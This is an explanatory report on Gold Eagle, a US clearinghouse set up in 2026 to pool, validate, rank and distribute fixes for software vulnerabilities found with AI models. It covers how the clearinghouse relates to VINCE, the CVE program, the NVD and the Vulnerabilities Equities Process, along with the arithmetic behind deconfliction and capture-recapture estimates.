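# How the Gold Eagle clearinghouse pools, validates and prioritizes AI-found vulnerabilities

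## What Gold Eagle is and why it was created

Gold Eagle is a United States government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that people find with the help of artificial intelligence. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use to do something the owner does not allow. President Trump ordered the clearinghouse in Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, and the White House (2026) announced its launch on July 14. Its job is to collect findings from companies and agencies, check them, rank them and help get fixes to the organizations that need them, especially operators, which run critical infrastructure such as banks, hospitals and water utilities. Companies take part voluntarily, and Gold Eagle cannot require them to fix anything.

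The Treasury Department leads the program with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. CISA also uses the name Gold Eagle more narrowly for software it released in August 2026 to take in reports, check them and spot duplicates. Officials have made few of the program's internal rules public. Much of what outsiders know comes from the order, a press call and CISA's short guidance, and outsiders fill the gaps with normal practice in the field.

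### From flaw to fix

In a hypothetical but typical case, dozens of commercial products include a free software library that reads image files. One of them is a program that a hospital uses to view X-rays. The library uses the picture size stated in each file without checking it. If the size is false, the library writes data past the end of the memory it set aside, and an attacker who chooses that data carefully can run commands on the hospital's computer.

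On day 1, a researcher runs an AI model on the library's source code, and the model flags the faulty lines. The flaw is still only a suspicion, so the researcher has to validate it, which means confirming that it is real, can be reproduced and matters for security. To do this, the researcher builds a malformed image and crashes the library with it. On day 4, the researcher writes privately to the maintainer, the person or group (often unpaid) who looks after the project. This process is called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maker of the software first, and publishes once a fix is ready or a deadline passes.

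Two other teams have scanned the same library, and within a week they report the same flaw in different words. The maintainer has to notice that all three reports describe one bug and merge them, which is called deduplication. If the teams had agreed beforehand who would scan what, which is called deconfliction, the maintainer would have received only one report.

The maintainer releases a corrected version, the patch, on day 30. The flaw also receives a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalog that lets everyone refer to the same bug by the same name. But the X-ray program still contains the old copy of the library. Its vendor ships an update on day 50, and the hospital installs it on day 80, after checking that it does not break the scanners. Between days 30 and 80, anyone, including attackers, can compare the library's old and new versions and work out what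 the flaw was. A hospital with a machine too old to patch might disconnect it from the network instead. The term "remediation" covers both removing a flaw and reducing its risk by other means.

The hardest work can come after a patch is released. In 2021, a flaw turned up in Log4j, an open-source logging library used in a great many products. CISA, companies and others needed months of joint work to find and fix the affected software, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Few vendors document the open-source code in their products.

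### More findings than people can handle

The clearest measure of the load is the number of new CVE records. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts them from the CVE Program's files. Its monthly figures add up to 39,718 records for 2024 and 47,801 for 2025, a 20% rise. The 2026 total had reached 109,348 by December 5. The severity labels below come from a standard 0-to-10 score, where "high" starts at 7 and "critical" at 9.

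| Month | All records, 2025 | All records, 2026 | High or critical, 2025 | High or critical, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,249 | 4,275 | 1,804 | 2,035 |
| April | 4,028 | 5,649 | 1,770 | 2,561 |
| July | 3,725 | 9,756 | 1,667 | 5,421 |
| October | 4,235 | 17,001 | 1,718 | 8,492 |

The year began much like 2025, but by October the monthly CVE count was four times as high as a year earlier. The gap was even wider in November, at 17,223 against 3,009, but November 2025 was the quietest month of its year. Forecasters did not expect an increase this large. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* gave a mid-year estimate that the running total passed in September, and by mid-November *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) was reporting a six-figure total.

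The timing suggests that AI caused a good deal of the rise. Epoch AI notes a large jump around April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as able to find vulnerabilities on its own. Selected partners had the model before that date, and OpenAI followed with its own models in April and May. However, CVE counts track publication rather than discovery, and changes in record-keeping affect them. Help Net Security points out that two large catalogers, GitHub Security Advisories and VulnCheck, had expanded their work and added records for old flaws. This inflates the 2026 count somewhat, but it probably does not explain most of a fourfold increase in which high and critical records grew faster than the rest.

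A more serious reservation is that a rise in disclosures may not mean more urgent work for defenders. The forecast found that the patching burden stayed flat when it counted only the flaws that attackers use or will probably use soon, which are a small fraction of all new disclosures. It was written before the months when disclosures rose most steeply, so the finding may be out of date. If it still holds, defenders most need a way to pick out the few dangerous flaws quickly, and a clearinghouse that merely collected reports would add little.

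The government's existing system for sorting vulnerabilities was already struggling to keep up. The National Institute of Standards and Technology runs the National Vulnerability Database, where its staff add severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records. In an April notice, NIST (2026) said it had processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and had still fallen behind. Since April 15, it has added this information only to records that meet its priority criteria.

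Fixing flaws lags further behind finding them. Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its Claude models find in open-source software and what happens to them. On November 2, 2026, it listed 37,966 candidate findings (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, more than half of them without that outside review, and had released patches for 629, or about one reported flaw in eight. Those patches must still be installed on the affected machines.

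Some of this gap is normal, because patches take time to write and maintainers will decline to fix some real bugs that are barely reachable. But Anthropic says human review limits the pace, and it acknowledges holding confirmed bugs that it lacks the capacity to report. Faster scanning therefore mostly adds to the backlog. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on its scanning program with about 50 partners, had already reported that the main limit had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them.

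The queue does not by itself show that a new federal body is needed. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, told GovCIO Media & Research in *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that shared findings could help local governments and other small operators, which may lack the staff to find and handle flaws alone. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, was less sure how much is new. He told CyberScoop that policymakers could probably duplicate some existing channels for sharing threat information, and that they still had to learn whether AI changes the threats themselves or only the tools behind them.

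### What the executive order requires

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's official text, covers the clearinghouse in one sentence, Section 2(d). It gives the Secretary of the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse." The Secretary must consult the National Cyber Director, who advises the President on cyber policy; the Secretary of War, acting through the Director of the National Security Agency; and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Director of CISA. The AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure participate through "voluntary collaboration."

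The sentence then gives the clearinghouse three tasks:

- It "coordinates and deconflicts scanning for software vulnerabilities", which means settling who searches where.
- It "discovers and validates such vulnerabilities". The clearinghouse therefore has to look for flaws as well as receive them.
- It "coordinates and prioritizes remediation and distribution of vulnerability patches", which extends its work past the finding to the fix and its delivery.

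The wording is broader than the usual description of Gold Eagle. It refers to software vulnerabilities in general, with no requirement that an AI found them. It is also thin. The sentence contains no ranking criteria, no deadlines for disclosure, no rules on who may see an unpatched flaw, and no authority to compel a company to scan, report or patch. The contrast with the paragraph just before it, Section 2(c), is instructive: there the President tells CISA to issue binding directives on the defense of civilian federal agencies, and to make security tools easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The government can give orders to its own agencies. Under Section 2(d) it can only invite the private sector. (Section 3 sets up something else again, a voluntary arrangement for early government access to powerful AI models.)

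The order didn't provide any money either. Its provisions depend on available appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Treasury made no specific request for the clearinghouse in its fiscal year 2027 budget. The paper also warns that gathering sensitive threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target.

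### The July launch

The 30 days ended on July 2. On July 14, the White House publicly announced Gold Eagle and said it had already begun to take in and prioritize vulnerabilities from across industries and to "coordinate scanning verifications," a phrase it did not explain. It named Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as the agencies involved, alongside open-source partners and critical infrastructure companies. The White House promised that the program would reduce duplicate scanning and give defenders inside and outside government prioritized information on threats and fixes.

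According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, a senior White House official said on a press call the same day that the clearinghouse was receiving and validating findings, and that a team of government and industry engineers was working to triage, prioritize and fix them. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute had helped build the intake platform. The official expected the search for flaws to use commercial models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The official also warned that the effort relied on the 2015 Sharing Act, which protects companies that share cyber threat information and was then due to expire in September. The official told CyberScoop and other outlets that a "step function change" in the scale of discovery justified the program.

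The White House announcement described a system built to "receive and patch" flaws at unprecedented speed. But according to the official on the call, the system was already receiving vulnerabilities in July while administrators were still creating a way to distribute them to the people who needed them without leaks.

The announcement also left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the program. The White House named no participating company or open-source project, though SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) expected Anthropic to be one. It gave no figures for findings received, confirmed or patched, so nobody could test the claim about speed and scale, and it published no rules for ranking flaws. SC Media noted that the White House also hadn't said which agency would handle daily operations, how the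 program would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing work. A month later, the experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but they saw a use for the program in helping organizations decide what to patch first.

CISA released the Gold Eagle software with Treasury on August 14. Jamison (2026) explains in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* that the software does the first sorting of incoming reports. Those that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure open a case in VINCE, the web platform that finders, vendors and coordinators already used. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), quotes CISA's guidance that people with a "traditional" disclosure should keep submitting it directly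 to VINCE.

### The path of a finding through Gold Eagle

Together, these statements give a rough sequence. The stages below are listed in the order of standard practice, but the program may overlap some or run them in a different order.

| Stage | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the search | Teams settle who scans which software | Official: a task in the executive order; the White House promised less duplicate scanning |
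| Finding | Engineers scan code with AI models | Official: a task in the order; the senior official named Mythos |
| Submitting | Finders send in reports | Official: intake was running at launch |
| Checking and merging | Reviewers confirm that flaws are real and combine duplicates | Official: validation is in the order; CISA's software supports both steps |
| Disclosing | The maker of the software learns of the flaw privately | Official: CISA opens VINCE cases for qualifying reports |
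| Ranking | Staff decide which flaws need attention first | Official that it happens; the launch included no criteria |
| Fixing | Someone writes and tests a patch | Partly official: the senior official described a joint engineering team |
| Distributing | Patches and advice go out to operators | Official as a task; the secure system was unfinished in July |
| Installing | Operators apply the patch or reduce the risk another way | Standard practice: the operator decides |

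The fixing stage is the least clear. In ordinary disclosure, the maintainer or vendor writes the patch because they know the code and control its releases. The official's joint team could be writing patches and offering them to maintainers, or helping maintainers test their own. Writing patches would spare an unpaid maintainer with several hundred reports waiting much of the work, while help with testing would spare them less.

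## How Gold Eagle fits with existing federal programs

Federal agencies were receiving, numbering and scoring vulnerabilities long before Executive Order 14409, and Gold Eagle depends on those existing programs. The Stack's *Gold Eagle* calls the new system "a lot like the old one" in its headline. The White House acknowledged this reliance at the launch, when it credited the clearinghouse to "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government," but it did not name the programs. CISA provided some of that detail in its August 14 fact sheet, which explained how the Gold Eagle software works with VINCE.

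### VINCE and coordinated disclosure

CISA runs a coordinated disclosure program for flaws that a finder and a vendor can't easily settle between themselves. Its longtime partner, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated disclosures since 1988. CERT/CC built the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE) and opened it in 2020 to replace an email-based process, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

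The image library from the earlier example shows why a platform helps. Suppose the maintainer never answers, and dozens of vendors ship the library in their products. The researcher reports the flaw, and a coordinator opens a case, works out which vendors use the library and invites them into one private discussion. There the vendors can check whether their products contain the flaw, compare fixes and agree on a date for the coordinator to publish an advisory. With email, the coordinator would have to keep dozens of separate conversations consistent.

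CERT/CC coordinates only some of the reports it receives. It considers whether the vendor has stopped replying (typically for about two weeks), whether the flaw affects several vendors, whether it could cause nationwide or worldwide damage, and whether the reporter wants to stay anonymous. Most ordinary bugs meet none of these conditions, and the finder deals directly with the maintainer. If CISA applies similar tests to reports that arrive through Gold Eagle, it will never open a case for many real flaws, and it isn't clear what would happen to them.

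VINCE handles flaws in products. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Platform* describes a separate platform where the public can report weaknesses in federal agencies' internet-facing systems, such as websites. The platform routes each report to the agency responsible. Officials have announced no connection between it and Gold Eagle.

### Which way the reports travel

Published accounts disagree about whether a report reaches Gold Eagle before VINCE or after it.

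According to Jamison's summary of the fact sheet, Gold Eagle's software sorts the reports before any case opens in VINCE, which remains CISA's primary disclosure tool. K&L Gates had described the same order two weeks earlier, with Gold Eagle as a separate platform that gathers AI-generated reports and routes selected ones to VINCE.

Steptoe, another law firm, says the reports move in the opposite direction: anyone can report a flaw through VINCE, which then refers it to Gold Eagle for triage and mitigation. In a third version, Software Engineering Institute spokesman Paul Ruggiero told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE "will ingest AI-scale vulnerability reporting," use automation and AI to analyze and rank the reports, and deliver them to CERT/CC. GovCIO Media & Research also placed Gold Eagle inside VINCE.

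The launch-day press call probably caused some of this confusion. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told reporters that the platform built with Carnegie Mellon's help would be the "intake portion" of the clearinghouse. He then described a hub for coordination and dissemination inside the clearinghouse, which The Record printed as "VINTS." The article gives VINCE's full name, so "VINTS" is a misspelling rather than a second system. A listener could easily have concluded that the intake platform and VINCE were the same thing.

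Much of the disagreement comes from using the name "Gold Eagle" for both a program and a piece of software. The program includes VINCE, so a report filed in VINCE is in some sense already in Gold Eagle. The software receives reports before VINCE does and passes the qualifying ones to it. CISA released the software, so its account of how the software works deserves the most weight.

Steptoe's version may still be partly right. As quoted in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, CISA wrote that Gold Eagle amplifies its ability to triage incoming reports "within the VINCE platform." That could mean the software also examines reports already filed in VINCE, for instance by comparing them with AI findings to spot duplicates. CISA would have good reason to do this, since human researchers and AI models will often find the same bug. But the quoted guidance doesn't describe reports being sent from VINCE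 back to Gold Eagle.

Whichever meaning is used, the two accounts differ on where reports go. Ruggiero described them going to CERT/CC, while CISA described them entering its own disclosure program. The difference hardly mattered to a finder in August, because both organizations worked in VINCE, but it began to matter in September.

### The move to VINCE-NT

*New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026) reported that on September 17, 2026, CISA launched VINCE-NT ("New Technology"), a replacement for VINCE that it hosts and manages itself. CERT/CC explained in a notice on its *Vulnerability Reporting Form* that anyone reporting to CISA after November 17 must use VINCE-NT, where CISA would manage all its own casework. People can still contact CERT/CC through the old VINCE, which is managed separately.

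*CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the new platform improves triage, automates steps for publishing advisories, and better supports cases with many parties. CISA also now calls a vendor or maintainer a "supplier," a product a "component," and a finder a "reporter." Advisories will describe each product's status in a form closer to CVE records and to the Common Security Advisory Framework, a standard for machine-readable advisories. This should help an operator's tools pick out the relevant warnings without someone reading each one.

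CISA planned to move active cases over several weeks and leave inactive ones in the old system. French asked the agency about the platform's security improvements and use of automation but received no reply before publication. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* that the official in charge of vulnerability response was also preparing to leave during the changeover.

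Neither French nor Poireault mentions Gold Eagle, and CISA wrote its August guidance before VINCE-NT opened. If CISA manages all its casework in VINCE-NT, as CERT/CC's notice indicates, it probably now opens a case there for each Gold Eagle report it takes up. CISA also told users that managing the platform itself would improve integration with its internal tools, which presumably include the Gold Eagle software. However, if Ruggiero's description still holds, AI-found flaws also go to CERT/CC, which still uses the old platform.

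This split could produce the duplication that Gold Eagle is supposed to prevent. For example, a bank might submit the image-library flaw through Gold Eagle, and CISA would open a case in VINCE-NT. An independent researcher who found the same flaw might follow CISA's August advice to "continue to use VINCE" for traditional disclosure and file it in that older system, where it would reach CERT/CC. Unless CISA and CERT/CC compared their queues, the library's maintainer would hear from two coordinators about one bug, possibly with two publication dates.

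### CVE numbers and the National Vulnerability Database

A flaw that goes through disclosure usually gets a CVE number. CISA funds the CVE Program, and the nonprofit MITRE operates it. Several hundred organizations, many of them software vendors, assign the numbers. CISA told users that VINCE-NT supports work on flaws that "may receive a CVE ID," so Gold Eagle should add to the CVE list indirectly, through its disclosure cases.

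Gold Eagle's job includes spotting duplicate reports before a flaw is disclosed, which the CVE list can't do. An organization can reserve a CVE number early, but the public record normally appears only when someone discloses the flaw. When three teams privately report the same bug in the image library, they have no shared number to show that the reports match, so somebody has to compare the technical details.

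After disclosure, Gold Eagle depends on accurate CVE records, because operators' scanning tools need them to recognize which flaws affect the software they run. In September, CISA published a white paper on improving the quality of CVE data. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts doubted it would do enough. The white paper did not address the problem of software identifiers, the standard names that let a tool match a flaw to an installed product. If these are wrong or missing, a hospital may not notice a flaw in its software even after Gold Eagle has checked and ranked it. CISA also had not released the baseline figures that outsiders would need to measure progress.

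The program's legal footing is also unsettled. It nearly lost its funding in April 2025, before CISA extended the contract at the last minute. In August 2026, Congress was considering a proposal to formalize the program. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* that officials warned rigid rules could limit the program's ability to adapt.

CISA can also add its own information to CVE records, such as how urgent a flaw is, in a separate section that leaves the original publisher's text unchanged. Gold Eagle's conclusions would fit naturally there once a flaw is public, although officials have announced no such plan.

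NIST's National Vulnerability Database comes next in the chain. NIST still lists every CVE there, but since April it has analyzed only certain groups. ITPro lists these as flaws in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software that meets an earlier executive order's definition of "critical." NIST aims to analyze the first group within one business day. It labels the remaining records "Not Scheduled," as MeriTalk reported, and anyone who wants one analyzed has to ask by email.

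Gold Eagle could add to NIST's backlog because, if it works as intended, it will turn more raw findings into confirmed flaws and then CVE records. NIST's criteria give no special priority to flaws that came through Gold Eagle. For example, suppose a confirmed flaw affects a control program that only local water utilities use. If no attacker has exploited the flaw and the program doesn't count as critical software, NIST will publish the record without a score. The utility would then have to rely on the vendor's score, CISA's additions to the record, or any ranking Gold Eagle sends out. Providing that ranking is one of the better arguments for Gold Eagle, but it only helps if the ranking reaches the utility.

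### Industry bodies and sector centers

CISA has worked with companies through several bodies. The best known is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which it set up in 2021 so that agencies, technology companies and security firms could share information and plan responses together. The Collaborative's work overlaps with the "voluntary collaboration" expected of Gold Eagle under the executive order, though its remit was much wider than finding and fixing flaws.

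Some of those relationships have since weakened. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Trump administration ended an important collaboration mechanism and froze many of CISA's partnerships with infrastructure operators. The mechanism appears to be the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which the Department of Homeland Security closed in March 2025. The council had given companies legal protection to meet privately with agencies and advise them jointly. Without it, companies may be more careful about discussing unpatched weaknesses with competitors and officials. Gold Eagle may therefore be replacing some of what the same administration ended, and it has to work with partners who remember that break.

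Information sharing and analysis centers each do similar work within one industry. Most are member-funded nonprofits. They collect warnings from government and members, remove what doesn't apply to their industry, and pass on the rest. Two days after the launch, WaterISAC, the center for water utilities, circulated a summary titled *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). This was ordinary news-sharing, but a patch notice could reach utilities the same way. Treasury may not know whom to contact at a small utility, but these centers already do. The White House announcement did not state a role for them.

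### Whether the government could keep a submitted flaw secret

A company that gives the government an unpatched flaw may worry that an intelligence agency will want to use it. Under a formal procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, agencies decide whether to tell the vendor about a flaw or keep the knowledge restricted for a time. They weigh the flaw's value for intelligence, military or police work against the damage it could do if someone else found it. The U.S. government's charter for the process, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favors disclosure unless there is an overriding interest in using the flaw.

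The National Security Agency (NSA) has a role in both this process and Gold Eagle. Inside Privacy notes that it serves as the process's Executive Secretariat, the office that receives submissions from other agencies. Treasury also had to consult the NSA, among other agencies, about the clearinghouse. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence partly by exploiting software flaws, so it has an interest in keeping some of them secret. None of this shows that the NSA can see Gold Eagle's queue, since Treasury could consult it on how to set up the clearinghouse without giving it access to the contents.

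K&L Gates warns that the Software Engineering Institute's duty of disclosure to its sponsor may "interact in complex ways" with the confidentiality that submitters expect. The Department of War, which includes the NSA, sponsors the institute as a federally funded research and development center. Companies trust such centers with sensitive data because they must operate independently and free of conflicts of interest, but the centers must also disclose their affairs fully to their sponsor.

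*White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws* explains that a flaw must be newly discovered and not publicly known to enter the process. Under the charter, a flaw is publicly known once its vendor is aware of it, so a flaw submitted for disclosure falls outside the process if the vendor already has it. A flaw that reaches Gold Eagle first could still qualify until someone tells the vendor. The clearest candidates are flaws that government engineers find in the clearinghouse's own searches.

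The government would usually gain little by withholding a company's own submission, because the company could tell the vendor at any time. If the practice became known, few companies would submit anything again. These are reasons to expect restraint, but a cautious lawyer would prefer a written rule. Neither the order's sentence on the clearinghouse nor the White House announcement contains a promise that submissions will stay out of the process. CISA and Treasury could resolve this with a short public statement.

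### Whether the government needed a Treasury-led body

Three experts told Cybersecurity Dive in August that the government was wrong to create a new body or to put Treasury in charge. The table shows how much of Gold Eagle's work other programs already did. Entries marked "inferred" are based on how the programs work rather than on an official statement.

| Function | Existing channel | Gold Eagle's relation to it |
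|---|---|---|
| Dividing up scanning | No comparable federal program | New |
| Receiving reports about products | CISA and CERT/CC, through VINCE and now VINCE-NT | Adds a channel for AI-found flaws in bulk |
| Checking and merging reports | Coordinators, case by case | Repeats the work with more automation |
| Contacting vendors | VINCE and VINCE-NT | Feeds it |
| Numbering flaws | CVE Program | Feeds it through disclosure cases (inferred) |
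| Adding scores and product data | National Vulnerability Database | Adds to its workload (inferred) |
| Deciding whether to withhold a flaw | Vulnerabilities Equities Process | No stated link |
| Working with companies | CISA's collaboration bodies | Overlaps |
| Warning operators | CISA and the sector centers | Overlaps; the centers have no stated role |

Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, rejected the project outright. He said the private sector was already doing a great job and that Congress had made CISA responsible for raising awareness of vulnerabilities. He thought the government should restaff CISA and rebuild its relationships with industry. Noah Ringler, who formerly led AI policy at the Department of Homeland Security, questioned why the government needed a separate clearinghouse when it could put more resources into existing structures.

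CISA says Gold Eagle supplements existing work. In the release that GovCIO Media & Research quotes, the agency wrote that the growing volume of AI findings requires "new tooling that supports the core VINCE platform." That is a reasonable case for the software, because coordinators who open cases one at a time can't absorb tens of thousands of machine-generated reports, and none of the older federal programs sorted reports on that scale before disclosure. But it doesn't answer Ringler, because CISA could have built the same tool as an upgrade to VINCE.

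A stronger argument for a new body is that it could work across agencies. CISA can't direct the Department of War, and neither agency supervises banks. Steptoe argues that Gold Eagle is unusual for its express collaboration with the AI industry and its "unifying reach across multiple federal agencies." A shared clearinghouse could stop several agencies from scanning the same library, which an upgrade to VINCE would not do. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security and a coauthor of the international standards on vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that deconflicting agencies' own scanning was a more "realistic win" than trying to coordinate researchers around the world. These points support an interagency program, but they don't explain why Treasury should lead it.

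The usual defense of Treasury's role is its relationship with the banks. Treasury knows them well, and its officials can probably reach a bank's security chief faster than CISA officials can. Large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos, so they had early experience with AI scanning and probably had many findings to share. K&L Gates expected banks to be an early point of contact for Gold Eagle.

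That helps with recruiting, but it matters much less once a bank has handed over its findings. A bank that scans its systems will find many flaws in software that other people wrote, including open-source libraries. Someone then has to contact the maintainers, and Treasury has no history with them. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that researchers, maintainers and vendors have decades of trust in CERT/CC and working relationships with CISA, while Treasury "has neither the coordination mission nor those relationships."

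In *Gold Eagle*, a post on the site of her company, Luta Security, Moussouris wrote that the clearinghouse could become "the connective tissue this moment needs" if the government ran and funded it well. She also pointed out that it overlaps with several new industry programs. Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security company Chainguard and launched one of those programs, saw a narrower use for Gold Eagle. He told Cybersecurity Dive that few people would report a new flaw to the government first, but that they might turn to it when a flaw "needs national coordination." CERT/CC has long handled such cases, so Lorenc's version of Gold Eagle would look a lot like a larger CERT/CC.

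The critics have the stronger argument about leadership. The public record contains a good reason to involve Treasury but very little reason to put it in charge. CISA released the intake software, and CISA and CERT/CC have the staff who know how to run a disclosure case. How much harm Treasury's leadership does depends on what it controls day to day. If Treasury mostly recruits banks and settles disputes between agencies, the awkward structure may do little harm. If it decides which flaws go forward, or when a vendor hears about one, its inexperience could delay fixes and drive away maintainers the program needs.

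The law also limits how Treasury can use the Software Engineering Institute, a research center sponsored by the Department of War. According to K&L Gates, such a center can work for other agencies only under limited authorities, and only when private companies can't readily supply the same service. Treasury therefore can't direct the institute as it would an ordinary contractor. It needs a suitable agreement, and the terms would show who instructs the institute and who can see the unpatched flaws it holds.

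## Dividing up the search for flaws

Deconfliction comes first because it settles who looks at which software. Without it, teams tend to pick the same targets, since the most widely used libraries are the obvious place to start. The senior official at the July launch told The Record that Gold Eagle would keep people from wasting resources "fixing or scanning for the same vulnerabilities." Cybersecurity Dive described the aim as spreading vulnerability hunters and their AI tools across as much software as possible, with a heavy focus on open-source code.

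Suppose three teams can each scan 100 software packages a month. If they all choose the 100 most popular packages, they cover only 100 between them, whereas dividing up a list of 300 would let them cover all 300 with the same effort.

One scan won't find everything, though. Suppose each package contains 10 flaws and any scan finds six of them, regardless of what earlier scans found. Three scans of the popular 100 would find about 936 of their 1,000 flaws. One scan of each of the 300 packages would find 1,800 flaws, but only 600 of those would be in the popular packages. The teams would give up 336 flaws in popular software to find 1,200 in less popular software. That is a good trade unless a flaw in a popular package does more than about three and a half times as much harm as one in a less popular package, which is quite possible for a library that thousands of products include. A sensible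 plan would scan a small group of critical packages several times and most others once.

### What a coordinator would need

Dividing the work requires a shared list of targets, ranked by something like how many operators depend on each one. The list also has to show who has access to each target's source code. Anyone can scan an open-source image library, but usually only the vendor has the source code of a hospital's X-ray program.

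The coordinator then needs a record of who scanned which version, and with which tool. The choice of tool can make a large difference. Anthropic reported that Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. The extent of the scan matters too. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes a scanning tool that can examine a whole codebase, part of it or a single change, so two teams could both truthfully report having scanned a library after covering very different amounts of code.

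The hardest part is assigning the gaps without revealing unfixed flaws. CERT/CC warns in its disclosure guide that even a casual remark about finding "some interesting things" in a product can prompt someone else to look for flaws there. If a coordinator asked a team to recheck one library's image reader, the team could guess why. A list of important packages that nobody has scanned would also help attackers. The coordinator could reduce both risks by assigning a few targets at a time, without giving reasons, and by storing scan results separately from the assignments.

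Officials have not described any of these three things for Gold Eagle. CISA's software, as Jamison describes it, works on reports that people have already submitted, so it can catch duplicated work only after both teams have done it. A database of reports also can't replace a record of scans, because it leaves out scans that found nothing. A package with no reports may be free of flaws or may never have been scanned.

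The closest official hint is the unexplained phrase "coordinate scanning verifications" in the White House announcement. It could mean tracking completed scans, or it could mean deliberate overlap, with a second team asked to repeat a scan and confirm the result.

### What overlapping scans can reveal

Some overlap between searches is worth the duplicated effort, because it lets a coordinator estimate how many flaws nobody has found. The method is called capture-recapture, and ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

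Suppose scanner A finds 60 flaws in a library and scanner B finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. (These numbers are invented as well.) Together they have found 80 different flaws. A found 30 of B's 50, or 60%. If B's findings are a fair sample of all the flaws in the library, then A found about 60% of the total, so the total is about 100:

60 × 50 / 30 = 100

About 20 flaws therefore remain unfound. This estimate is rough because, with numbers this small, chance alone gives the total a 95% range of about 85 to 115.

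The calculation assumes that the scanners are independent, meaning that B is no more likely to find a flaw that A found than one that A missed. Similar AI models probably violate this assumption. They learn from much of the same public code, and flaws that are easy for one to spot are likely to be easy for another. Suppose the library really does have 100 flaws, and A and B again find 60 and 50, but this time 45 are shared. The estimate falls to 67. The scanners have found 65 different flaws, so the coordinator would conclude that only two were left when there were really 35. The estimate would also leave out flaws of a kind that neither model can recognize.

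Other mistakes push the estimate up. If reviewers fail to notice that 10 of the 30 shared flaws match, they count only 20 and the estimate rises to 150. The estimate also rises when teams specialize in different kinds of flaw, because their findings overlap less than chance would predict. The coordinator can trust the result only if both scans covered the same version and someone has validated the findings and merged the duplicates.

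The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum when the models are similar. A coordinator could improve it by pairing scanners that work differently, such as an AI model and a human team. The overlap needn't reduce coverage much. In the 300-package example, the three teams could all scan the same 10 packages and still cover 280 in total. Gold Eagle's software could supply the overlap count if staff record who sent each duplicate.

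### How often people find the same flaw

Before AI scanning, researchers disagreed about how often different people independently find the same flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of about 200 exploits for undisclosed flaws. They estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records of more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and phone software, to estimate a yearly rate of 15% to 20%. The gap makes some sense, because people who stockpile exploits prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find, while many researchers look for flaws in browsers.

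The best-known case from that period is Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. Google and the security company Codenomicon found it at about the same time. When the second report arrived, the OpenSSL team suspected a leak, and the flaw quickly became public. CERT/CC treats this as a failure of coordination. In its guide, it also advises considering how much interest a product was attracting when judging whether two discoveries were independent. Two teams may find the same flaw without any contact because the same product had caught their attention.

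AI has probably made rediscovery much more common, though the evidence so far comes mostly from people who receive reports. The website of Akrites, an industry program, warns that a popular library can receive one flaw "described five different ways from five reporters in one week" (quoted in Wheeler, 2026). In the discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), the open-source maintainer Jeremy Stanley was tempted to assume that others could trivially find any flaw a researcher had found with a language model, and to stop keeping such flaws secret while working on a fix. Alan Coopersmith replied that other maintainers facing similar floods of reports, including those of the Linux kernel, seemed to agree.

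Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, made a related criticism of Akrites. He argued that flaws found by language models are not secret in the first place, so confidentiality might only delay the fixes. Someone replying to him thought this would change once the easy flaws were gone, because finding the rest would take more than access to a frontier model.

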